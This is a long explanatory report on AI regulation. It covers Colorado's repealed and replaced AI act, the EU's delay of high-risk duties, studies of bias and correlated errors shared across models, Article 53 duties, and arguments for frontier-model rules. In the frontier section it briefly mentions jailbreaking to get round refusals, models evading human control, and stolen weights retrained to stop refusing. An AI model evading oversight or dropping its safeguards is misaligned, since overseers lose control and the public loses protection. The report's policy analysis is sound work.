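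On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the act. It argued that the act violated its right to free speech, because xAI would have to redesign or retrain Grok to fit Colorado's view of fairness. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, the department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended discriminatory effects but allowed some discrimination to promote diversity. Prentzel (2026), in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI*, reports that the department also claimed the act's paperwork would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups".

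The equal-protection argument is strongest where a company could meet its duty only by adjusting scores according to race or sex. But reducing bias doesn't always require that. The developer of the American care algorithm reduced its bias by changing what the algorithm predicted.

The judge has not decided who is right. On 27 April he approved an agreement between xAI and the attorney general, described in Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. xAI agreed to wait for the state's final rules before asking for a preliminary injunction, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the act until 14 days after a ruling on that request. Lawmakers introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit may have added urgency, but the framework for revision was already public when xAI sued.

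The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that companies use in consequential decisions, and no longer refers to high-risk AI. The table compares the main duties, drawing on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, all written for businesses.

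| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision |
| Discrimination | Duty to take reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty |
| Impact assessments | Deployers complete one every year | No such duty |
| Developers' information for deployers | Includes training data summaries, harmful uses and known discrimination risks | Less extensive documentation |
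| Warning the attorney general | Developers disclose known discrimination risks within 90 days of discovery | No such duty |

Most of the remaining duties concern individual decisions. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, lists notice before a company uses the technology, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data, and human review. Developers and deployers must also keep records for three years.

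Supporters of replacing Colorado's 2024 AI act say it required too much of companies. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the new law to growing concern about overregulation, and Mondaq notes that even some consumer advocates had criticised the old one. The replacement passed with "broad bipartisan support", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

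The replacement may help individuals with their own cases, but it does less to uncover bias against a whole group, because it drops the duties that best fit the argument for testing AI before its use. A rejected applicant who receives an explanation can correct a false entry in her file. She still can't tell whether the tool rejects people like her more often, because that requires data on thousands of applicants. Developers and deployers are better placed to check, and the 2024 act gave them a legal reason to do so.

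The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though the xAI case could delay it. The attorney general set a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Although the earlier act has been repealed, a July 2026 federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentions it, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

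### The EU's postponement

The EU kept its duties for high-risk AI but delayed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

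According to the regulation's preamble, the technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures the Act requires. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how, at a higher cost than lawmakers had expected. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Fixed dates make planning easier, but companies will face the same problem in December 2027 if the standards are late again.

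The preamble's claim that these changes simplify the rules without reducing protection is hard to accept for the period of the delay. Until December 2027, the provider of a recruitment tool doesn't have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though someone rejected by the tool can still use discrimination and data protection law. A company that prepared for August 2026 has also spent money that its competitors could put off spending.

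The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from the start. Companies often update their software, which may bring many of these tools under the rules, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid major redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so an old benefits model like the Dutch one would have to comply by then.

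Some of the changes are permanent. The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not count as having a safety function. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

### Have the rules reduced harm?

To measure whether a rule reduces discrimination, researchers would need to know which employers use which tools and how applicants fared before and after the rule took effect, and they would need the same data from comparable employers the rule doesn't cover. New York's law provides very little of this. The published audits probably over-represent tools with good results, and when a company replaces a tool with human reviewers, no law requires it to report their biases. Discrimination in New York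 hiring could have fallen or risen since 2023 without the audits showing it. In Colorado and the EU, the duties have not applied to anyone, so there are no results to study.

Because the duties had not yet begun in Colorado and the EU, supporters had no record of success to point to when companies complained about the cost. Companies could estimate their expenses in advance, while the people the rules would protect might never learn that they had benefited. This may be why support weakened in both places, but it doesn't show whether the rules would have worked.

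Better-designed rules could at least produce the missing evidence. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. They also recommend that each audit identify the version of the tool and the period its data cover. Employers should also keep old audits online so that researchers can follow a tool over time.

The AI Act avoids some of New York's problems. It places most duties on the provider, which knows more about the tool than an employer does, and under the draft guidelines human involvement alone would not exempt a tool. Providers must also register in a database the minor Annex III tools they treat as exempt, so researchers will be able to count these claims, which they could not do with New York's employers. But a provider that wrongly decides its product has no listed use will not appear in the database,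 and an authority will have to find it some other way.

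## Why do rules on uses leave a gap for general-purpose models?

New York's hiring law and the AI Act's high-risk rules both apply to particular uses of AI. The company that trains a general chat model usually has no particular use in mind, so such rules require very little of it, even though its choices affect every product other companies build on the model. The final AI Act filled this gap with separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

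### The supply-chain argument

A company that builds a tool to rank job applicants chooses the task before it collects data. Wang and colleagues note that developers of such tools often work directly with the customer, so both know the final use and can foresee the harm it might do. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Customers may use the same model to write children's stories, draft contracts or check code, and the developer will learn of some uses only after release, if at all.

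Supporters of separate rules argue that if lawmakers put every duty on the firm that turns a model into a product, and none on the developer, the firm often couldn't carry out those duties. It typically pays to send text to the model over the internet and get text back. It can write standing instructions, filter the answers and sometimes fine-tune a copy. But it can't check whether the training data left out some group of patients if the developer keeps the data private. It also can't afford to train a replacement because, according to Wang and colleagues, large general-purpose models need roughly 100 times more computing than earlier systems.

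A single fault can also recur in every product built on the model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities the model gained in training, and that nobody can see all of them from a single application. If a hundred firms use the same model, each may see a small part of the same problem and mistake it for a quirk of its own product. The developer could look for the fault once and correct it for all hundred.

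The firms' lack of access follows from how companies sell these models. But the claim about recurring faults needs evidence that faults pass from a model into products, and that products sharing a component fail the same people.

### Do faults pass from a model into products?

The cheapest way to build a product on a language model is to write instructions, or prompts, for it. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), researchers at Apple compared the biases of language models with and without such prompts. They measured the correlation between the two sets of biases, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation for gender was at least 0.94 in a task that involved working out whom a pronoun refers to. In question answering, it was at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion. The researchers also tried several kinds of prompts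 meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

An earlier study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), found correlations of at least 0.92 even after researchers told the models to be fair or to be biased. The instructions could still have raised or lowered the overall amount of bias while the same occupations kept the strongest stereotypes.

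Fine-tuning gives the downstream firm more influence. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tested models on two classification tasks, including identifying people's occupations from their online biographies. Differences in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in bias, and reducing the original model's bias before fine-tuning had little effect. But the downstream firm might also find the problem hard to fix. Changing the associations in the fine-tuning data changed behaviour only occasionally, and only in models that had no earlier general training.

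A firm that only writes instructions for a model therefore seems to inherit most of its biases, while one that fine-tunes the model can add its own. A law that put all the responsibility on either the developer or the firm using the model would miss some causes of bias. These studies measured stereotypes, so they are weaker evidence about other faults, such as wrong advice about a drug.

### Do products with a shared part fail the same people?

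Suppose that three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would reject the same good applicant 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three in fact reject the same 0.5% of good applicants, that is five times the rate expected by chance. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used this ratio in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) to test whether systems with shared parts tend to fail the same people.

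Researchers trained groups of simple models on German credit records and American census data. In some groups, all the models were trained on the same records, while in others each model was trained on a separate sample of the same population. Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, although their error rates were almost identical to the others'. An inspector who checked only each model's accuracy would have missed this difference.

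Sharing a general-purpose model gave mixed results. In the language tests, which could compare only men and women as groups, failures overlapped most when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of it. In tests on photographs of celebrities, failures overlapped most among models built separately from scratch. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suspect that these models had all picked up the peculiarities of the same small set of photographs. All the models were small by today's standards.

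*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined nine commercial systems, three each for images, speech and text, on eleven datasets. In every setting, all three systems failed on the same cases more often than would be expected by chance. This could be because the systems share training data, or because some cases, such as a blurred photograph or a mumbled sentence, are hard for any system.

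In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models from many companies give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement arises simply because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others.

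Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A hospital that buys a second product to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects, and the overlap in errors may grow as models improve.

The same researchers simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed a quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead interviewed the top quarter as ranked by a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Comparing with random choice overstates the models' effect, since some applicants are unsuited to a job and every sensible employer would turn them down.

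*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These high correlations are weak evidence of a shared fault. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be wrong in the same direction each time.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, distinguished shared bias from shared good judgement. They asked ten language models from ten providers to choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If the models had chosen at random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The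 figure was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers.

Most of the increase came from growing agreement about who was better qualified, which is what an employer would want. But the models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones, and in eight of the ten models post-training had worsened the treatment of older applicants. For the Olmo family of models, the researchers could trace most of the age bias to a particular step because the developer had published copies of the model from different points in its training. An employer who has only the finished model could find the bias but not its source. The main weakness of the experiment is that it used short, artificial profiles rather than full CVs.

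Evidence from real applicants comes from an older kind of software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, examines 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% failed the screening for all four. At the average rejection rate of about 42%, four unrelated decisions would reject roughly 3%. Of those who applied for ten, 4% failed for all ten, also more than chance predicts.

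The researchers ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment, in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment matched what unrelated decisions would produce, which suggests that the common vendor made a difference. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, including the kinds of jobs and the countries they cover. Because pymetrics built separate models from the same games, this is evidence about shared components in general, not about language models.

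Even if the same people lose everywhere, it's not obvious that a shared system does more harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of jobs limits how many people can be hired. If three people compete for two jobs, one will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or two. An applicant who comes second at one company may be first at the next, once the winner has left the market. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine. The simulations by Kim and colleagues partly support this view. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get ones they wanted, though employers were worse at hiring the best candidates.

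This answer works well for hiring, where a job that one applicant loses goes to another, but less well for medical advice or legal research. If an assistant misses a heart attack, no other patient benefits, and a second assistant built on the same model may miss it too. Hedden and Raghavan's point about finding discrimination also supports duties on model providers, since a shared fault is only easier to find if someone with access looks for it.

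Duties on individual providers would still address only part of the problem, because many of the overlaps in these studies are between models from different companies, which no provider can detect from its own records. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that compare models.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

Article 53 of the Act gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must

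- keep technical documentation on the model, including how they trained and tested it, for regulators who request it;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including when rights holders object to the use of their work;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

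A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence has only the copyright and summary duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. The exception makes sense because anyone can then examine the model. But a small software firm may not have the staff to do so, and it has no legal right to the information that a closed model's provider would have to give it. Publishing the weights also doesn't reveal what was in the training data.

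These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but according to Uuk, the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most large providers have signed the Code of Practice, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both therefore have to show in another way that they meet the documentation and copyright duties.

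Under Article 25, a company further down the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider then generally has to cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access they will give.

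### A hospital's triage assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that reads nurses' notes in the emergency department and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A software firm built it by writing instructions for a general chat model and fine-tuning the model on past cases. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, so the assistant is high-risk, and it probably also counts as a medical device.

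| Organisation | Legal role | Main duties | What it can't easily do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose model | Article 53 duties, and an agreement with the software firm on information and access | Foresee how the assistant will work in this hospital |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Test and document the assistant, plan for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment | Inspect the training data or retrain the model |
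| Hospital | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the assistant, monitor it, keep logs and report serious incidents | Examine either the model or the firm's changes to it |

A public hospital would also need to assess the effect on patients' fundamental rights. The software firm's role is clear without Article 25, because it sells a new system under its own name. Article 25 would matter if the hospital bought an ordinary chat subscription and its staff wrote triage instructions for it. The hospital would then turn a general assistant into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties, perhaps without realising it.

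Suppose the model tends to treat breathlessness as less urgent in older patients. Its provider tested it on medical exam questions, where the problem didn't show up. The software firm tested the assistant on 2,000 past cases and found good overall accuracy, but the sample included too few breathless older patients to reveal a pattern. Nurses at the hospital overrule some of the assistant's suggestions, but each nurse sees them as isolated mistakes. All three organisations may have done roughly what the law requires while the fault continues to affect patients.

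If the firm eventually finds the pattern, it can send every breathless patient over 65 straight to a nurse. That protects this hospital, but other products built on the model still have the fault. To find the cause, the firm needs the provider's help, and Article 53 may not require enough of it. The minimum information the provider must give downstream firms includes the model's acceptable uses, its technical format and the origin of its training data, but not its error rates on tasks such as triage. The written agreement could fill this gap. But as Wang and colleagues note, a few companies supply most of these models and have great market power, so a small firm may have to accept whatever terms they offer.

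Updates cause a similar problem. If the provider replaces the model with a newer version, the firm's tests were run on a model it no longer uses. The firm would have to repeat them, and it can do so in time only if the provider announces the change or keeps the old version running.

If a patient sues, a court may struggle to divide the blame. Under an American rule for product parts, a supplier is generally liable only if the part was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. The rule works for a brake pad, which remains a separate object inside the car. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes the part, so experts would have to work out which company's training caused the wrong suggestion. The case would then take longer and cost more, which favours the companies over the patient.

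### A patient who asks the chat model directly

If the same patient stays at home and describes the breathlessness to an ordinary chat service, no software firm tests the answer and no nurse can overrule it. There is also no deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes people who use AI for personal purposes.

The company that runs the chat service is the provider of both the model and the system. It has to meet the Article 53 duties and tell users that they are talking to a machine. But it offers the service for general use, so it doesn't have the high-risk duties that the hospital's supplier has. Under the draft guidelines, it would take on those duties if it advertised the service as a way to check symptoms, regardless of its terms of service.

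American law also relies heavily on purpose. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and the Food and Drug Administration judges intent largely from what the maker claims. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, but not software that advises patients. But a company that makes no medical claims for its chat service can still argue that it isn't selling a device, however specific its answers are.

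The patient with the least protection is thus using the product with the fewest rules. A use-based law can't easily prevent this, because the patient chose the use. To protect this patient, a duty has to apply to the chat service or the model, whatever its advertised purpose. The Article 53 duties do apply, but they mostly require paperwork and don't require the provider to test medical advice.

### The case against rules for models

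Wang and colleagues agree that general-purpose AI differs from task-specific AI. They think this difference makes models a poor target for regulation, and that lawmakers should instead regulate what people do with AI and what happens as a result.

Wang and colleagues argue that one set of rules can cover tools for hiring, lending and choosing tenants, because these tools all help someone make a decision about a person and so raise similar worries about fairness and explanation. The uses of a chat model have no such common feature. A children's story may contain unsuitable material, a legal draft may cite invented cases or expose a client's secrets, and generated code may have security holes. A rule that covers all of these has to leave out the details that make each one risky. It has to rely instead on the model's technical properties, such as its size or training compute, which are poor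 measures of most harms. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

They also doubt that anyone can test a general-purpose model properly. An evaluator can test a credit model on past loans that were not in its training data and count how often it is right. The target is clear, the possible inputs are limited, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A chat model has no single target, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that don't resemble real work. A customer's instructions or fine-tuning can also change the results. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that the answer depends partly on who uses the model and how.

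General-purpose AI has also created legal problems that older tools rarely caused. Chat models can reproduce copyrighted text, invent defamatory stories about real people, imitate a person's voice for fraud and perhaps help someone make a weapon. Each problem has its own body of law and its own experts, so a single AI law might not suit any of them. For example, copyright lawyers have spent decades arguing about fair use, while specialists in biological weapons try to stop harm before it happens.

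Finally, the supply chain makes it hard to assign responsibility. A model developer often can't foresee what a distant customer will do, and the law usually doesn't hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee. Telephone makers, for example, aren't responsible for crimes people plan by phone. New kinds of companies keep appearing between the developer and the user, so a law that lists each role can soon be outdated. A model may also be legal in the country where one company trained it but illegal where another company adapts it.

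Wang and colleagues use EU law on genetically modified crops to show how rules about technology can go wrong. The law covered plants altered by recombinant DNA techniques, in which scientists insert or change particular genes. Some seed companies switched to chemicals or radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce the same commercial traits. The new crops avoided the rules even though they may be no safer. An AI company could similarly redesign a model to stay below a technical limit without making it less harmful.

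Wang and colleagues allow rules with technical triggers as a last resort, on three conditions. A rule about uses or effects must be demonstrably impractical for the risk. The risk must be severe and plausible, and must come from the technology itself or its configuration. The benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms. They suggest that biological weapons could meet this test, because a rule that applies only after the harm comes too late. Another candidate is a requirement that image generators block sexual images of real people, since users can make and spread such images within minutes.

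### What only the model's provider can do

Wang and colleagues' objections are strongest against a law that tries to certify a model as safe for every use. No test of a chat model alone could show that the triage assistant works in a particular emergency department. The firm and the hospital have to test whether it works there, as the high-risk rules require.

But some duties make sense only for the company that trains the model. The hospital can't publish a summary of training content it has never seen, and the software firm can't remove a copyrighted book from a model that someone else trained. Schwab and colleagues give a more serious example. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends largely on its training data and safety training, and people may then make the images anywhere the model is available. A law that punished only those users would apply only after the model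 had made the images possible.

Wang and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say model providers should not be exempt from responsibility, because they keep access to the core parts of the system and control what they release. Their proposed filter for sexual images is also a rule about how companies configure the technology. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much a law should require of every general-purpose model, including those nobody expects to be dangerous.

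Article 53 would probably not pass the three-condition test for all the models it covers. A rule on uses clearly can't produce information about training data, so the duty to provide it meets the impracticality condition. But a model that mostly writes advertising copy poses no severe risk, and nobody yet knows whether the documentation helps downstream firms enough to justify the cost, since enforcement began only in August 2026. The test is also demanding for a duty to describe a product to the companies that buy it. It is better suited to bans and technical restrictions, which can stop a useful product from reaching the market.

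The criticism that model-level rules are shallow applies to Article 53, but this would be more worrying if the article stood alone. Under the AI Act, the model provider supplies information that the software firm uses to test a particular product. This fails if the information is too general to be useful, as it might be for the triage assistant. Requiring providers to pass on known faults and announce model updates in advance would make the duty less shallow without requiring them to predict every use.

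Most other governments impose duties based on how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Of the twenty, only the EU had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and that duty applies only to models with systemic risk.

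This may reflect what these governments can enforce more than what they think is right. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that countries without a frontier developer can do more by governing how people deploy AI than by trying to constrain foreign companies. They also report a disagreement over whether the EU's rules will help anyone outside the EU. Some expect providers to apply the safety measures in the Code of Practice everywhere, because making a different model for each market would be expensive. But documentation is much cheaper to vary, so a provider can give European customers the full set and everyone else the minimum. A hospital outside the EU could then buy an assistant built on the same model and know less about its faults.

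## Why regulate frontier models before anyone uses them?

Article 53 of the AI Act requires model providers to give information to companies that want to build reliable products. It does little to stop someone who wants to use a model to attack a computer network or make a weapon. Such a person has no product to certify and no reason to obey a rule on hiring tools, and may do the damage before any authority knows. Supporters of frontier rules therefore want developers to meet some duties before they release a model, or even before their own staff start using it.

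### The argument

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the case at length. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not necessarily all agree with every claim. They count a highly capable model as frontier if it *could* have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has found them. Their examples include helping with weapons and cyberattacks, and evading human control. In 2023 they thought no existing model had such capabilities yet.

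Their argument has four premises:

1. A new model may have a dangerous capability that its developer neither predicted nor noticed.
2. Once many people can use the model, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse.
3. Capabilities spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft, to people whom no regulator can control.
4. Some of the harm would be so serious that penalties or compensation afterwards would not be enough.

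They conclude that rules should apply while a company is developing a model, when it releases the model, and afterwards.

The paper calls the first three premises the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem. The fourth gets much less space, but the conclusion depends on it. A photo editor can also have features its maker overlooked, and people can misuse it or copy it illegally, but nobody wants the government to inspect it before release, because the harm would be small.

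Users sometimes discover capabilities after a model's release that its developers overlooked. For example, language models solved problems better when users told them to reason step by step. Fine-tuning and access to tools such as search engines can also improve a model after its release. A test before release therefore measures only the capabilities that testers know how to elicit.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users have found ways to word requests that get around these refusals, which is called jailbreaking. Many dangerous abilities also have good uses. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help engineers repair them, but it can also help criminals exploit them.

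The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 but far less to run, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Capabilities can also spread through imitation, though less reliably. Stanford researchers spent under $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on the output of an OpenAI model, but later research suggests that this method doesn't match the larger model's capabilities.

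If these premises are right, rules for hospitals, banks and employers will miss the people who matter most. A regulator can't find and fine a foreign government or an anonymous criminal with a copy of the weights the way it can a hospital.

Some duties would make sense even if one of the premises were false. A developer that could predict every capability of its models would still have to guard the weights of any model it knew to be dangerous. Even perfect safeguards on a chat service would not help after a theft, because a thief who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

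### From the premises to duties

A model may have capabilities that nobody has noticed, which is a reason to test it before release. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to check for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training, and they want outside experts to examine the model too. The results would determine how the developer may release the model, which their paper illustrates with four levels of risk.

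| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer some school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can summarise biology research but has no new ideas | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model, perhaps for a year |
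| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help design vaccines, and could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Add strong safeguards, check customers' identities and monitor use |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Don't release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

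Misuse is hard to prevent, which is a reason for safeguards and monitoring after release. The paper suggests repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months, since users may have found new ways to improve the model. The developer should also be able to withdraw the model at short notice. It can't do that once it has published the weights, so the paper recommends delaying the open release of dangerous models, although it describes open release as valuable in general.

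Developers have a duty to protect a model's weights because capabilities spread quickly. This duty has to begin before release, since a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists. All of these measures also depend on facts that only the developer has, which is the argument for having developers report to the government.

Anderljung and colleagues group their proposals into three "building blocks":

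- standards, which developers, independent experts and consumer representatives would write together and keep revising;
- visibility for regulators, through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers;
- compliance, through voluntary certification, penalties or, for the most dangerous activities, a licence.

Regulators could require a licence to release a model, as they require approval for medicines, or to develop one. American aircraft makers, for example, need a special certificate to test an experimental plane, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens have to register and accept inspections. The 2023 paper described licensing as excessive for the models of the time. It also warned that licensing could concentrate the market in a few companies, and that regulators who rely on the industry's expertise may end up serving its interests.

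The proposals also assume that tests can detect the dangers they are designed to detect. The authors admit that evaluation methods were at an early stage and that a shallow outside review could give false assurance. Their argument shows why a good test would be valuable, but if the available tests were poor, a developer could follow every rule and still release a dangerous model.

### What about narrow but dangerous models?

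The 2023 definition leaves out narrow models, even very dangerous ones such as a model built to make compounds more toxic or pathogens more virulent. Anderljung and colleagues say the harm from such a model is intended or at least foreseeable, so it is easier to identify the developer and hold it liable. They think existing laws should already cover such cases, and that lawmakers should urgently fill any gaps.

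This reasoning works for a model built to find poisons, but less well for one of the paper's own examples, in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. The system identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules it predicted would be at least as deadly. The harmful purpose came from the system's users, and its developer may have intended it only for medicine.

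Specialised biological models, which learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences, can raise the same difficulty. A model that helps to design a useful protein might also help to design a harmful one, and its developer may not know which harmful tasks it can do. Such models can also spread quickly. The paper gives AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins, as one example of proliferation. Two years after DeepMind announced it, other researchers openly released OpenFold, a similarly capable model that needed much less training data and was quicker and easier to run. A dangerous model could spread in the same way, though nobody presents either of these as a weapon.

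The exclusion therefore seems too broad. The argument about overlooked capabilities, misuse and proliferation applies to any biological model with a wide range of possible uses, even if it can't write text. The rules might still need a different trigger, because a training compute threshold set for the largest language models could miss a much smaller biological model. Some later definitions are wider. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, counts models at the limit of capability in "specialized domains" as frontier AI.

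### Do capabilities really appear suddenly?

The claim that a model's dangerous capabilities can surprise its developers drew on research into "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have but smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Anderljung and colleagues cite unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples.

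In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps might be a mirage, because all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look sudden (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it will complete the task about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). At 80% per step it will succeed about 11% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. Someone who looked only at the final score would see almost nothing and then a rapid rise, even though the model's accuracy on each step had been improving all along.

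Later experiments suggest that scoring doesn't fully explain these jumps in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. The last two are continuous measures that register small improvements, so they can't create a jump the way all-or-nothing scoring can. Yet all three improved markedly only after the model's training loss, its error at predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures, but these concern features such as word length and vocabulary,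 so they are weak evidence about weapons-related abilities.

Even a real jump in ability could be predictable. Training loss usually falls smoothly as developers use more compute, so a developer that knew the level of loss at which an ability appears could estimate when its next model would reach it. But that level is hard to find for an ability that no model has yet shown.

In reply to the mirage argument, Anderljung and colleagues say that all-or-nothing results are often what matter. A self-driving car, for example, either crashes or doesn't. They add that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure will predict the final result. In mathematics, a wrong answer might count as nearly right because the number is close, or because the student made only one mistake in the working.

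The mirage argument weakens the case for treating every new model as a complete surprise. In the ten-step example, a developer that measured each step would have had plenty of warning. But that warning would have come from testing the model, which the proposed rule requires. The premise depends only on the weaker claim that developers can't yet forecast dangerous capabilities well enough to do without tests. The abilities that users discover after release support this claim whether or not any ability is emergent.

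### Is safety a property of the model?

Wang and colleagues object to rules for general-purpose models on the grounds that the harm depends on the use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument, about misuse, in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it.

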